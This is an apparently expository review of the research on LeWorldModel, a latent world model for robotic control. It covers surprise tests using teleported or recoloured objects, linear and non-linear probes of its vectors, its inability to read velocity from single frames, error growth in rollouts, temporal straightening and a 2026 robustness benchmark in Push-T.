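The colour change is meant to show that LeWorldModel does not react equally to every sudden change. In Push-T the comparison is uneven, because Maes and colleagues moved both the dot and the block but recoloured only the block. The dot's jump alone might have caused much of the spike in surprise. Moving only the block, or recolouring both objects, would have avoided this. TwoRoom and OGBench-Cube do not have this flaw, because the same object is moved in one condition and recoloured in the other.

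A weak response to colour could also arise because the encoder leaves colour out of its vectors. A recoloured block would then get almost the same vector as before, and surprise could not rise whatever the predictor had learned. Training could favour this, because each object keeps the same colour throughout and colour does not help to tell one moment from another. Dropping colour might even help a model plan. The test would then be like showing a colour change to a colour-blind infant, and the missing response would not be evidence about what the model has learned of physics.

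Hristov and colleagues' results count against this explanation, at least for the released Push-T model. They recoloured the block in the final frame only, either blue like the agent or orange, and matched the two versions for how much of the picture changed. The predictor's forecast was identical in both cases, so any difference in error had to come from how the encoder represented the new frame. The blue block produced a larger error in 233 of 256 episodes, by 0.49 on average, which shows that the encoder does record colour.

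This removes one objection to the preprint's test and strengthens another. If the encoder records colour and surprise responds to it, the model is sensitive to appearance. The response also depends on which colour researchers choose, so a weak response to one recolouring may not hold for others. When Hristov and colleagues matched a shift in hue to the visible effect of an action in Push-T, the shift raised the error more than reversing the action did. They caution that equal changes in the picture may not be equally predictable.

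A new object can cause surprise even if it moves normally. *Probing LeWM* (2026), a personal research post, describes a test in which a red rectangle slid smoothly across Push-T frames. Surprise, measured there by the angle between the predicted and observed vectors, rose as soon as the rectangle appeared and returned to normal after it left. Surprise fell sooner when the predictor's earlier frames also contained the rectangle. The rectangle's motion was physically possible, but the training data contained no such rectangle.

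Researchers also disagree about how a good model should respond to a colour change. Hristov and colleagues point out that a sudden change of colour may violate the expectation that objects keep their properties. *Depth-Regularized JEPA World Models Learn More Transferable Representations* (2026) counts colour swaps and jumps in brightness as violations, alongside teleportation and reversed time, in its tests on outdoor robot video. A higher surprise score counts as success in those tests, while in LeWorldModel's test a low score for colour supports the authors' case. Infants start to notice colour changes much later than jumps in position, but this does not settle which response is right for a model.

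#### How much physics the test covers

Even if the spike occurred because the jump was impossible, it would be evidence only about continuity, which teleportation breaks. The preprint's surprise test includes no event that breaks solidity or gravity while leaving the object's path unbroken, and none in which an object passes behind a screen.

The existing TwoRoom environment could be used to test solidity by moving the dot through the wall at its usual speed, well away from the door. The change between frames would be as small as in any ordinary step, so a spike in surprise would be hard to attribute to the size of the change. A random jump may also carry the dot past the wall, but it breaks continuity too, so it would be unclear which violation caused the spike.

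The preprint's abstract makes the broader claim that the model "reliably detects physically implausible events". Detecting an event requires a rule for deciding when surprise is high enough to count. Maes and colleagues report that average surprise rises, but not how often such a rule would miss a teleportation or raise a false alarm in an ordinary scene. Hristov and colleagues also did not test such a rule for LeWorldModel. They judged the evidence insufficient to say that the model's error tracks physical validity in either TwoRoom or Push-T.

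### The best case for the test

The paper's strongest evidence comes from OGBench-Cube, where LeWorldModel was the only one of the three models whose surprise rose consistently and significantly when the cube jumped. PLDM and DINO-WM are also trained to predict the next frame's vector, so their failure suggests that this training doesn't guarantee a pass. DINO-WM's failure is especially striking because it has a pretrained encoder. In the other two environments, all three models responded to the jumps, but only LeWorldModel did so without also responding significantly to colour changes.

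The teleportation test also helps separate surprise at a jump from surprise at an unfamiliar image. In the two flat environments, a frame after a jump resembles many training frames, which show the objects in many positions, whereas a recoloured object is new to the model. If only the novelty of a single image mattered, colour changes should have caused more surprise than jumps, but Wu and colleagues found the opposite in all three environments. This comparison is similar to the control in the infant experiments that keeps the impossible event from looking newer than the possible one, although it does not correct for the size of the jump.

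Wu and colleagues also found that better training on the effects of actions widened the gap between jumps and colour changes. Their model, Fork-JEPA, has the same encoder and predictor design as LeWorldModel but also trains on pairs of different actions that start from the same simulator state. In TwoRoom, its error was 7.5 times as high for a jump as for a colour change, compared with 1.3 times for LeWorldModel. Its ratio was also higher in the other two environments. The gap may therefore partly reflect how well a model has learned what actions do, although Fork-JEPA's training differs in other ways too.

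The cube result is less clear for DINO-WM. A model can fail this test because its ordinary errors are so large that they hide the effect of a jump, and Hristov and colleagues' Push-T figures suggest that this could be happening. At three-quarters of full action strength, reversing the actions raised LeWorldModel's error about thirtyfold, from 0.008 to 0.254, while DINO-WM's rose about 1.4 per cent, from 0.219 to 0.222. DINO-WM's encoder represents each frame in far more detail, and much of that detail may be hard to predict. Even if the model has a real expectation about an object, violating it could therefore change the total error very little. Nobody has published the same comparison for the cube task, so this is only a possible explanation there.

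PLDM's weak result on the cube may partly reflect its loss weights, which Maes and colleagues tuned on Push-T alone.

The planning results are also evidence against using the cube test to rank models by physical understanding. DINO-WM planned slightly better than LeWorldModel in the cube environment, even though DINO-WM's surprise did not rise significantly when the cube teleported.

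## What the latent vectors record about objects

Maes and colleagues trained probes on the finished latent vectors to find which features of a scene the encoder has kept. Surprise cannot show this because it is only one number per frame. The probe results are the best support for Correio's statement that the model recognises spatial relations, but they also show that the vectors hardly record several physical quantities.

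### How a probe works

The simulator provides the exact position of every object in each frame. Researchers freeze the trained encoder, pass frames through it, and pair each resulting vector with the true value of some quantity, such as the block's horizontal position. They fit the probe on some pairs and test it on others.

A linear probe gives each of the 192 numbers a weight and adds up the results:

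reading = *w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + … + *w*₁₉₂*z*₁₉₂ + *b*

Fitting sets only the weights and the constant *b*, so the linear probe works well only if some weighted sum of the numbers follows the quantity closely. A non-linear probe is a small neural network that can combine the numbers in more complicated ways. If it succeeds where the linear probe fails, the vector contains the information, but in a form that a weighted sum can't recover.

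Maes and colleagues give two scores for each probe. The mean squared error is the average squared difference between the probe's reading and the true value. They seem to have scaled most quantities to a variance of 1, because the error is close to 1 wherever the readings are unrelated to the true values. On that scale, always guessing the average would score about 1. The correlation *r* measures how closely the readings rise and fall with the true values. Other papers report *R*², the share of the variation that the readings explain, which is about *r*² for a well-calibrated probe. An *r* of 0.9 therefore leaves about a fifth of the variation unexplained.

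A probe can have a high *r* and still have a large squared error, because *r* isn't affected by errors of scale or offset. For the yaw of the robot's hand (its rotation about a vertical axis), DINO-WM's linear probe had an *r* of 0.828 but a squared error of 3.317, far worse than guessing the average. Its readings rose and fell with the true yaw but were much too large, or shifted. LeWorldModel's probe had an *r* of only 0.124 and a squared error of 0.980, about the same as guessing the average.

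Even an untrained encoder preserves some information about a picture. In *A weekend trying to teleport objects in Yann LeCun's world model*, the blogger orikabeli found that a randomly initialised encoder gave an *R*² of about 0.20 for the block's position in Push-T. LeWorldModel's scores are far higher, so most of the information its probes recover comes from training. *LeWAM* (2026), a paper on a related model that also predicts actions, reports that when LeWorldModel was trained without the second term of its loss, its *R*² on Push-T fell to zero for both the block and the agent.

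### Scores in Push-T and OGBench-Cube

In Push-T, Maes and colleagues probed three quantities. Each cell below gives *r* for the linear probe and then for the non-linear one.

| Push-T | LeWorldModel | PLDM | DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent location | 0.974 / 0.998 | 0.955 / 0.993 | 0.977 / 0.999 |
| Block location | 0.986 / 0.999 | 0.938 / 0.994 | 0.997 / 0.999 |
| Block angle | 0.902 / 0.990 | 0.745 / 0.972 | 0.979 / 0.995 |

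LeWorldModel beats PLDM on every row and comes close to DINO-WM, even though DINO-WM has a pretrained encoder. The block's angle is the hardest quantity to recover with a linear probe, but a non-linear probe recovers it almost perfectly. Part of that difference may come from how angles are numbered. Orientations of 359 and 1 degrees are nearly the same, but the numbers are far apart, and a linear probe fits that jump poorly because its output is a weighted sum.

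The choice of probe can also change which model looks better. *Fast LeWorldModel* (2026), which introduces a faster variant, repeated the Push-T probes on both models. Linear probes recovered the block's angle more accurately from the original model's latent vectors, but non-linear probes did better with the variant's.

The OGBench-Cube probes covered more quantities, and the scores vary much more.

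| OGBench-Cube | LeWorldModel | PLDM | DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block position | 0.997 / 0.999 | 0.985 / 0.999 | 0.991 / 0.998 |
| Hand position | 0.991 / 0.998 | 0.974 / 0.993 | 0.996 / 0.999 |
| Gripper | 0.938 / 0.976 | 0.876 / 0.967 | 0.943 / 0.982 |
| Joint positions | 0.706 / 0.742 | 0.695 / 0.728 | 0.808 / 0.870 |
| Joint velocities | 0.095 / 0.386 | 0.115 / 0.536 | 0.763 / 0.852 |
| Hand yaw | 0.124 / 0.213 | 0.056 / 0.117 | 0.828 / 0.917 |
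| Block yaw | 0.062 / 0.164 | 0.061 / 0.106 | 0.176 / 0.304 |
| Block orientation in full | 0.087 / 0.224 | 0.066 / 0.218 | 0.257 / 0.411 |
| Average of all quantities | 0.477 / 0.584 | 0.464 / 0.600 | 0.725 / 0.799 |

LeWorldModel's vectors record the positions of the cube and the hand very accurately, but they record very little about the orientation of either or how fast the arm's joints are moving. Averaged over all the properties tested, DINO-WM does much better than LeWorldModel, which does about as well as PLDM.

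The two failures on yaw probably have different causes. All three models do badly on the cube's yaw, perhaps partly because a plain cube looks the same after a quarter turn. The hand's yaw must be visible, because DINO-WM's probe recovers it from the same scenes, so LeWorldModel's encoder has lost information that the frame contained. Maes and colleagues suggest that fine rotation is hard to fit into a compact vector.

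The strong position scores hold up in other researchers' tests, at least in these environments. *LeWAM* reports that LeWorldModel's linear *R*² in Push-T is 0.95 for the object and 0.80 for the agent's state. In OGBench-Cube, the corresponding scores are 0.99 and 0.58. In two further environments, Scene and Puzzle, the object scores fell to 0.40 in one and 0.60 in the other.

LeWorldModel's recipe does not guarantee good position scores either. For *What Can Latent World Models Know?* (2026), Tan, Xu and colleagues trained similar small models in PokeWorld, a flat simulated arena where a robot finger pushes an object. When a model predicted only the next frame's vector and the second loss term had a weight of 0.1, as in LeWorldModel, the *R*² for the object's position was 0.05. Lowering the weight to 0.02 raised the *R*² to 0.85. These models had a different encoder and saw small greyscale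 images, so the same weight may not have the same effect in LeWorldModel. Still, a model can learn to predict its own vectors without making an object's position easy to read from them.

### Velocity and the single frame

The encoder processes one frame at a time, and a sharp still picture shows where objects are but not how they are moving. Suppose two Push-T frames are identical, but the dot is moving left in one and right in the other. The encoder gives both frames the same vector, so no probe can tell from it which way the dot is moving. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Frozen in a Frame* that if a picture depends only on positions, a vector made from that picture alone cannot reveal velocity, however large the encoder, unless velocity follows from position.

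That exception applies to OGBench-Cube, where a scripted routine moves the arm. An open gripper just above the cube is probably on its way down, so a probe can predict some of the motion from the pose. This could explain why the non-linear probe's score for joint velocity in LeWorldModel is 0.386 rather than zero.

DINO-WM's score is harder to explain, because its encoder is also an image model, yet its probes reach 0.763 and 0.852. Maes and colleagues attribute this to the richer visual knowledge it gained from pretraining. Since a still image does not show speed, pretraining can at most help the encoder keep more of the details from which a probe could guess the speed, such as the hand's yaw. If that is what happened, LeWorldModel's score is low partly because its encoder sees only a single frame and partly because it discards such details.

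A flaw in the test could also have raised DINO-WM's score. Zhang and colleagues first split their data frame by frame, which put neighbouring frames from the same episode in both the training and test sets. Their velocity probe reached an *R*² of 0.86, but this result disappeared when they assigned each whole episode to one set or the other. Neighbouring frames look almost alike and have similar speeds, so a probe can match a test frame to its neighbour and repeat the neighbour's speed. DINO-WM's far more detailed description of each frame would make such matching easier. The preprint does not describe how its frames were split, and Zhang and colleagues did not test DINO-WM, so this explanation of its score is a conjecture.

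Zhang and colleagues probed the released LeWorldModel models in all four environments. The probes recovered position with an *R*² of 0.94 to 0.98, but the *R*² for velocity was always within 0.005 of zero, even when the linear probe received the vectors of two or three successive frames.

The proof does not cover the result for several frames, because two frames do show movement. There is also reason to doubt that result. In TwoRoom, the dot's true position alone slightly predicted its velocity (*R*² of 0.077), presumably because the dot tends to head for the door. The vectors record position almost perfectly, so a probe on them should have done about as well, but it scored −0.002. The procedure may have missed velocity information that the vectors contained. Probes by orikabeli found little velocity information in the encoder but more in the predictor, which receives three frames in Push-T.

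### Quantities that nobody probed in the preprint

Maes and colleagues probed only one speed, the joint velocity in OGBench-Cube. They did not test for the velocity of the dot, the block or the cube, or for mass, friction, the force of a push or whether two objects are touching. They published no probes for Reacher.

Some of these gaps come from the environments. The preprint describes no variation in mass or friction between episodes, and a probe cannot be scored on a quantity that never changes. A test of either property would need objects that look alike but behave differently.

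In PokeWorld, the objects' mass, drag (how quickly they slow down) and stiffness on contact vary between episodes and are invisible in any single frame. Tan and colleagues gave a model 16 steps of input and then probed the state of its predictor. For a model trained on vision alone, a linear probe's *R*² was 0.13 for mass, 0.07 for drag and −0.03 for stiffness. A score below zero means the probe did worse on new data than guessing the average.

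Stiffness barely changes how an object moves, so a model can predict future pictures well without recording it. When Tan and colleagues also made the model predict touch signals, the score for stiffness rose to 0.43. The score stayed at about zero when they supplied touch as an input without asking the model to predict it. LeWorldModel predicts only the vectors of future pictures, so there is little reason to expect it to record properties that barely affect those pictures.

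### Being readable and being used

A high probe score means a researcher can extract a quantity from the vector, but the predictor may not use that quantity, or may use it wrongly.

Tan and colleagues found mismatches in both directions between how well a probe could read drag and how well the model forecast its effect. In one of their models, a probe read drag almost perfectly while an object glided freely, yet the model forecast longer glides when drag was higher, although higher drag should shorten them. In another, the probe read drag less well, but the forecast glides shortened with drag at almost exactly the right rate.

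LeWorldModel's planning results in Push-T are evidence that its predictor uses position. Its plans succeeded in 96 per cent of trials, and a model whose forecasts ignored the block would be very unlikely to move it to the right place so often.

A model can also use an object's position without representing it separately from other things. In the weekend experiment, orikabeli tried to edit Push-T vectors so that one object would appear to move while everything else stayed put. The simplest method found the direction in the encoder's activations that best matched a quantity, then pushed the activations along it. Separate non-linear probes, all with an *R*² of at least 0.984 on held-out frames, measured the changes in ten test frames.

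Edits to the latent vector moved the arm (the blue dot that the preprint calls the agent) by 60 to 340 pixels while the scene stayed coherent. Probes also read the block's position accurately, but every edit that shifted the block sideways shifted the arm by nearly as much. According to orikabeli, the likely reason is that the block moves only when the arm pushes it, so the encoder never had to learn to separate them. An accurate reading of the block's position therefore does not necessarily mean that the vector represents the block separately from the arm. The test was informal and did not involve the predictor, so it does not show that forecasts confuse the two objects.

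TwoRoom gives a different example of the gap between probes and performance. The only quantity probed there is the dot's position.

| TwoRoom | LeWorldModel | PLDM | DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear *r* | 0.996 | 0.996 | 0.824 |
| Non-linear *r* | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.999 |

LeWorldModel ties for the best linear score, but both rivals plan better in this environment. Maes and colleagues conclude that the vectors contain enough information and that the predictor or the planning procedure causes the weaker performance. Elsewhere, they suggest that the second loss term may leave the vectors poorly structured in such a simple environment.

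These explanations are compatible, because a probe and the planner use the vector differently. Suppose that two of the 192 numbers gave the dot's coordinates exactly, and the other 190 varied in ways that had little to do with distance. A linear probe would recover the position perfectly by giving those 190 a weight of zero. The planner would count them all, because it measures the distance between whole vectors. If each number had a variance of 1, the squared distance between two unrelated frames would average 384, with 380 coming from the 190 numbers and only 4 from the coordinates. The distance between vectors would then be a poor guide to how far the dot is from its goal, even though each vector contains the dot's exact position.

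### Decoded pictures and a map of the vectors

Maes and colleagues trained a decoder to inspect the latent vectors. It recovers the overall scene from a single vector, although LeWorldModel itself was never trained to reconstruct images. In longer forecasts for OGBench-Cube, the decoded images keep the layout and the cube's movement but lose the angle of the hand, which agrees with the probe results.

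Decoded pictures can show more than the vectors contain, because a decoder trained on one environment can learn its usual background and fill it in without using the vector. Better pictures also don't necessarily lead to better planning. When Maes and colleagues added picture reconstruction to the training loss, success on Push-T fell from 96 to 86 per cent.

The paper's other illustration is a map of Push-T vectors made with t-SNE, a method that reduces long lists of numbers to two dimensions while keeping neighbours together as far as possible. The researchers moved the agent and the block over a grid of positions, and nearby positions mostly stayed close on the map. This is consistent with the probe scores but doesn't provide an additional measurement.

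### When training must recover the true quantities

Probing a trained model shows what its vectors happen to contain. In *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026) asked when training is certain to produce vectors from which a linear probe can read the true state of the world. LeJEPA is the method from which LeWorldModel takes SIGReg, the second term of its loss. LeJEPA has no predictor. It pulls together the vectors of two related views, such as two nearby frames, while SIGReg keeps the vectors in a bell-curve distribution.

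Their theorem describes an idealised world and an idealised learner:

- A fixed set of underlying quantities, such as the angles of an arm's joints, determines each picture, and the picture contains enough information to recover them.
- The quantities are independent of one another, and each follows a bell curve that stays the same over time.
- Between one view and the next, every quantity keeps the same fraction *ρ* of its value and receives some random bell-curve noise.
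- The vector has exactly as many numbers as there are quantities.
- Training reaches the best possible score, with the vectors in a perfect bell-curve distribution.

Under these conditions, the vector must equal the list of true quantities, apart from a rotation or reflection. Each true quantity is then a weighted sum of the vector's numbers, which is the form a linear probe fits.

In the proof, the best encoder is linear because any nonlinear distortion of a quantity makes it less predictable, which raises the loss. For example, when *ρ* = 0.9, a number in the vector that simply copies a quantity has a correlation of 0.9 between successive views. The correlation is 0.9², or 0.81, for a purely quadratic function of the quantity and 0.9³, or about 0.73, for a purely cubic one. When each number has a variance of 1, its contribution to the loss is 2 − 2 × correlation, which gives 0.20, 0.38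 and 0.54.

Klindt and colleagues also proved that, among worlds with independent quantities, unchanging distributions and added noise, the bell curve is the only distribution that gives this guarantee. They showed too that slightly imperfect training causes only slightly imperfect recovery if the quantities follow bell curves. They checked the proofs with the program Lean, taking some standard mathematical results as given.

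The theorem does not cover LeWorldModel, which has a predictor, receives actions, and uses vectors of 192 numbers for scenes with far fewer moving parts. Adding a predictor made almost no difference in Klindt and colleagues' simulations (an *R*² of 0.988 with a non-linear predictor and 0.989 without one), but they have no proof for that case. The theorem also excludes speed, because a single frame does not show it.

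TwoRoom's dot has only two coordinates, so LeWorldModel has about 190 more numbers than it needs to record the dot's position. This surplus may help to explain the TwoRoom results. When Klindt and colleagues gave an encoder more outputs than it needed for a simple artificial world with two quantities, it filled the extra outputs with non-linear functions of those quantities. A linear probe could still recover both quantities, but a linear function of them explained only 61 to 73 per cent of the vector. In a second artificial world, the extra outputs mostly shrank away instead.

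### The robot-arm experiment

Klindt and colleagues tested the bell-curve condition on Reacher, whose two joint angles determine the arm's pose. They trained a small two-output encoder, separate from LeWorldModel, on two kinds of picture pairs. For even exploration, they drew the angles from a bell curve and changed them by random steps. For goal-directed data, they used the joint angles from LeWorldModel's 10,000 Reacher episodes, in which a trained program steered the arm to its targets.

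With even exploration, the encoder recovered the angles with an *R*² of about 0.95, as long as the two pictures in a pair were similar enough (*ρ* of 0.9 or more). With goal-directed data, the result depended on how many simulator steps separated the pictures.

| Steps between pictures | *R*², angles to vector | *R*², vector to shoulder angle | *R*², vector to wrist angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.39 | 0.71 | −0.03 |
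| 4 | −0.05 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| 16 | 0.44 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| 64 | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.77 |

The first column of scores measures how much of the vector is a linear function of the true angles, and it never exceeds 0.5. The other two measure how well a probe can recover each angle from the vector, and at eight steps both are about 0.8. So the goal-directed encoder learned a good deal about the pose, but represents it in a distorted form.

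The goal-directed data broke several conditions at once, so the experiment cannot show which one lowered the encoder's score: the wrist spent much of its time near two positions, the joints changed at different rates, and the shoulder could turn past a full circle. Klindt and colleagues also scored every encoder on evenly sampled poses, many of which the goal-directed encoder had rarely seen, so its lower score partly measures how well it performs on unfamiliar poses.

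LeWorldModel's own training data is all goal-directed. A simple routine heads for the door in TwoRoom, experts push the block in Push-T, a scripted routine moves the cube, and a trained program controls Reacher. LeWorldModel's frames are five steps apart, which falls between the four-step spacing, where the small encoder did badly, and the eight-step spacing, where it did best.

Even so, the low scores do not apply directly to LeWorldModel. Zhang and colleagues' position probes worked well on the released Reacher model, which learned from the same episodes. With 192 numbers to combine, a linear probe has a much better chance of tracking the true value, even if the vector as a whole is distorted. LeWorldModel's good position scores were measured in particular environments, and no theorem extends them to poses and arrangements that were rare in its training data.

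Goal-directed data also violates the condition that quantities vary independently. In Push-T, the arm stays near the block and pushes it, so their positions change together, and orikabeli could not edit the two positions separately. Klindt and colleagues recommend collecting data through exploration that resembles an even random walk. For Push-T, orikabeli similarly proposes adding training frames in which the arm and block are placed independently.

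## How well the model predicts motion

The probe results show how well the encoder describes a scene. The predictor forecasts how the scene will change, so Correio's statement that the system can anticipate trajectories depends on how well the predictor works.

Predicting one step ahead is an easy test. Successive frames usually look much alike, so a program that always predicts no change is often nearly right. A rollout is harder because changes and errors both add up over many steps.

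### How a rollout works

In Push-T and OGBench-Cube, the predictor can use a history of three frames. A rollout from three real frames goes as follows:

1. The encoder turns the three frames into vectors *z*₁, *z*₂ and *z*₃.
2. From these and the actions, the predictor forecasts the next vector, *ẑ*₄.
3. The oldest vector drops out. The predictor receives *z*₂, *z*₃ and *ẑ*₄ with the next block of five actions, and forecasts *ẑ*₅.
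4. The cycle repeats. From the fourth forecast on, the predictor works entirely from its own earlier forecasts, and no new frame corrects them.

Training does not prepare the predictor to continue from its own slightly wrong forecasts. Maes and colleagues trained it on four-frame clips, where it always forecast each frame's vector from the real frames before it.

Small errors can grow from one forecast to the next. Suppose each forecast enlarges the existing error in a block's position by 10 per cent and adds a new error of 1 pixel to the right. The block is 6.1 pixels off after five forecasts and 15.9 after ten.

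Maes and colleagues acknowledge that errors accumulate in this way, so they keep rollouts short when the model plans. The planning horizon is five predictions, or 25 simulator steps, which is about an eighth of an average Push-T episode. The goals in the planning tests are also taken from 25 steps later in a recorded episode. Successful plans are therefore evidence that the model's forecasts are useful over about 25 steps, but they are little evidence about longer forecasts.

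The preprint lists short planning horizons as its first limitation and suggests world models that work on several time scales as a remedy. The other limitations concern the training data, which must cover the environment well and include the agent's action at each step. Ordinary video does not record these actions.

### What the decoded rollouts show

The preprint's direct evidence on longer forecasts is a set of images. Maes and colleagues gave the model three real frames and a sequence of actions, had it predict what followed without seeing more frames, and used the decoder to turn the predicted vectors into images. In Push-T, the predicted dot and block stay close to their real paths. In OGBench-Cube, the model also predicts the cube's movement well, but not the gripper's angle.

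The preprint gives no error figures for these rollouts, such as the distance in pixels between the predicted block and the real one. It also does not report how many rollouts the researchers examined or how they chose the ones they printed. They could have measured the error by applying their existing position probes to the predicted vectors and comparing the results with the simulator's true positions.

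The decoded pictures are still some evidence that the model predicts motion, because the decoder has to get the changing positions of the dot and the block from the forecast vectors. If those positions stay close to the real ones over several steps, the predictor has captured some of the effect of the actions, at least in the episodes shown.

### How several frames reveal speed

The predictor can work out an object's speed from two frames, but not from one. If an object was at position 2, is now at position 3, and keeps its speed, it will next be at 2 × 3 − 2 = 4. With a third frame, the predictor can also work out steady acceleration. If an object moves from 0 to 1 to 4 with steady acceleration, its next position is 3 × 4 − 3 × 1 + 0 = 9. Three frames give the predictor the information it would need to learn something like these formulas, which nobody programs into it.

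In TwoRoom, the history is only one frame long, so the predictor has no information about how the dot was moving. One frame is enough if the dot's next position depends only on its current position and the action.

Push-T does not require much more. Zhang and colleagues found that the standard version uses the strongest possible damping, which stops objects from coasting. *DWM* (2026), a paper on separating an agent's effects from other motion, had to create versions of Push-T, Reacher and TwoRoom with a constant source of motion, such as drift. A model can therefore do well in the standard environments without learning that moving things tend to keep moving.

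Zhang and colleagues tested how well the released Push-T model predicts motion. They changed the damping so that objects would coast, and set up pairs of situations that looked identical in the current frame but had opposite velocities. They then let each situation run without any action. In the simulator, the two versions were more than 230 pixels apart after six seconds. In the model's rollouts, the separation was less than 1 per cent of the true one, and the direction of motion was right 47.5 per cent of the time, about the rate expected by chance.

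This result suggests that the Push-T model did not learn a general rule that motion continues. It does not prove that the design cannot learn inertia, because the model had never been shown a coasting object. A baby who watches a ball roll behind a screen may expect motion to continue, although the evidence that infants understand inertia is also limited.

The missing speed information also affects planning. A single goal image shows where objects should be, but not whether they should be at rest. The planner therefore cannot distinguish a plan that stops at the goal from one that passes through it. Zhang and colleagues built a model with a separate code for motion, calculated from the differences between frames. They compared it with a model that used only single frames. When the task was to stop at the goal, the motion code reduced the final distance from the goal by 55 per cent for a pendulum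 and 64 per cent for a pole balanced on a cart.

*LeHami* (Yalovetzky, Balestriero and LeCun, 2026) gives more favourable evidence on frame history. The researchers trained LeWorldModel's design on simulated systems in which speed matters, including a pendulum driven by changing forces. At the start of the rollout, probes that estimated the pendulum's speed from the encoder's vector did no better than guessing the average. The researchers' own design, LeHami, has speed built in and did far better at first, but its lead had disappeared by about ten steps into the rollout. They attribute this to LeWorldModel's predictor having received enough frames by then to infer the motion.

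They also replaced LeWorldModel's encoder with one that takes in three frames at once. This version was more accurate than LeHami in four of five systems. Researchers can therefore remove the blind spot for speed and keep the rest of the design.

### Errors over longer rollouts

*Fast LeWorldModel* measured how forecasts drift over 50 simulator steps, twice the planning horizon, in all four environments. At each step it compared the forecast vector with the encoder's vector for the real frame. LeWorldModel needs a chain of ten predictions to cover the 50 steps. The faster variant needs a chain of two because it forecasts up to five frames ahead directly from one starting vector.

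LeWorldModel's error was higher at every step in every environment and grew faster. In a decoded example, the two models' forecasts looked similar at first, but LeWorldModel's drifted visibly from the real scene after about 20 simulator steps, slightly less than the 25 steps over which it plans.

Each model has its own encoder, so the errors being compared are distances in two different latent spaces and may not mean the same thing physically. The paper also does not convert them into pixels or angles. The decoded pictures can be compared directly, but they are only examples.

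The paper on the faster variant reports that training LeWorldModel on its own rollouts, to teach it to continue from imperfect forecasts, reduced average planning success from 85.8 to 79.0 per cent.

Yalovetzky and colleagues measured the errors of longer forecasts in physical units. After 70 steps with the driven pendulum, LeWorldModel's predicted angle was off by an average of 0.98 radians, or about 56 degrees. That was only modestly better than always guessing the average angle, which would have been off by 1.17 radians. LeHami's error was 0.91 radians.

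The model's predicted states remained as varied as real ones, but they no longer matched the true state of the pendulum. A decoded frame from such a rollout could look realistic and still show the pendulum in the wrong place. The models in this test were newly trained on pendulum video, so the size of the error can't be assumed to apply to Push-T or the cube.

### Straight paths through the latent space

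Maes and colleagues offer another, indirect sign that the model has captured how scenes change. As the model trains on Push-T, the vectors for successive frames follow increasingly straight paths, an effect known as temporal straightening. The idea comes from a neuroscience hypothesis that people represent changing scenes as smooth, nearly straight paths.

The measure uses the step from each frame's vector to the next:

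*v*ₜ = *z*ₜ₊₁ − *z*ₜ

straightness = average of (*v*ₜ · *v*ₜ₊₁) / (‖*v*ₜ‖ ‖*v*ₜ₊₁‖)

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between two successive steps. It is 1 when the path continues in the same direction, 0 when it turns at a right angle, and −1 when it doubles back. Calculating it takes three points. In the table, the first two are always (0, 0) and (1, 0), so the first step is (1, 0).

| Third point | Second step | Straightness |
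|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| (4, 0) | (3, 0) | 1 |
| (2, 1) | (1, 1) | 0.71 |
| (1, 1) | (0, 1) | 0 |

In the second row, the step length suddenly triples, but the score stays at 1 because the measure reflects changes in direction, not speed.

LeWorldModel's paths became straighter than PLDM's, although its loss does not reward straightness and PLDM's has a term meant to make paths smooth. Maes and colleagues, who measured straightness "for curiosity", suggest that this happens because the second term of LeWorldModel's loss spreads out the vectors at each time step separately and does not constrain how they change over time. The encoder can therefore line up successive vectors, which the researchers call a form of "temporal collapse". They think this helps the model plan.

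Straighter latent paths might help planning. In *Temporal Straightening for Latent Planning*, Wang, Bounou and colleagues (2026) trained models to produce them. The direct distance between two vectors then became a better guide to how far apart the states were along a path the agent could follow, and planning succeeded more often. *Control-Geometry Straightening for Sampling-Based Latent Planning* (2026) added a straightening term to LeWorldModel and reports clearer planning gains on the cube and in TwoRoom than on Push-T.

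Straightness is much weaker evidence about physics. An encoder could score a perfect 1 by recording only the time since the start of the video, moving its vector the same distance in the same direction at every frame. Accurately recording the curved path of a thrown ball would give a score below 1. The measure also uses only the vectors of real frames, so it does not test the predictor's forecasts.

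Other comparisons also show that a straighter path need not mean a better model. *Toward Physically Grounded JEPA World Models for Goal-Conditioned Robotic Planning* (2026) measured straightness on 100 cube trajectories, and LeWorldModel had the highest average score of the models tested despite its lower planning success there. In *Sub-JEPA* (2026), however, a variant with a modified second loss term produced straighter paths than LeWorldModel in both Push-T and OGBench-Cube.

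### The May 2026 benchmark

On 31 May 2026, the technology news site Tech Times reported that current world models had proved brittle on a benchmark from LeCun's research group. The benchmark comes from *stable-worldmodel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026), a preprint whose twelve authors include all five people who wrote the LeWorldModel paper. *stable-worldmodel* introduces shared software for training and testing world models, which can change one feature of a scene at a time.

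The researchers used Push-T for the main tests. All the models learned from the same expert recordings. In each trial, the start and the goal came from the same recorded episode, 25 simulator steps apart, and the model had 50 steps to reach the goal. The table gives the percentage of successful trials. The first row uses expert episodes, and the others use episodes in which a program moved the dot at random.

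| Push-T condition | LeWorldModel | PLDM | DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert episodes, no change | 94 | 78 | 92 |
| Random episodes, no change | 50.8 | 50.8 | 20 |
| Background colour | 6 | 6 | 10 |
| Agent colour | 12 | 8 | 18 |
| Block colour | 22 | 18 | 18 |
| Agent size | 22 | 18 | 4 |
| Block size | 20 | 18 | 16 |
| Agent shape | 26 | 52 | 18 |
| Block shape | 12 | 14 | 8 |
| Agent velocity | 16 | 16 | 14 |
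| Position of the goal marker | 32 | 18 | 4 |

The model's 50.8 per cent success rate is for the random episodes. Tech Times reports it as the rate under "clean conditions", which makes the model look much worse at its ordinary task than it is.

The random episodes have the usual colours and shapes, but the objects move differently and probably end up in different places, because a random program does not push the block as an expert would. The fall from 94 to 50.8 per cent shows that the model's plans are far less reliable outside the situations that experts produce, even when the objects look familiar.

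Changing one thing in the scene lowered success further, to between 6 and 32 per cent. Apart from the two scores of 50.8, every figure in the table is an even whole number, which is what 50 trials per condition would produce. Differences of a few points between rows could therefore be due to chance, but the overall drop is too large and consistent to be.

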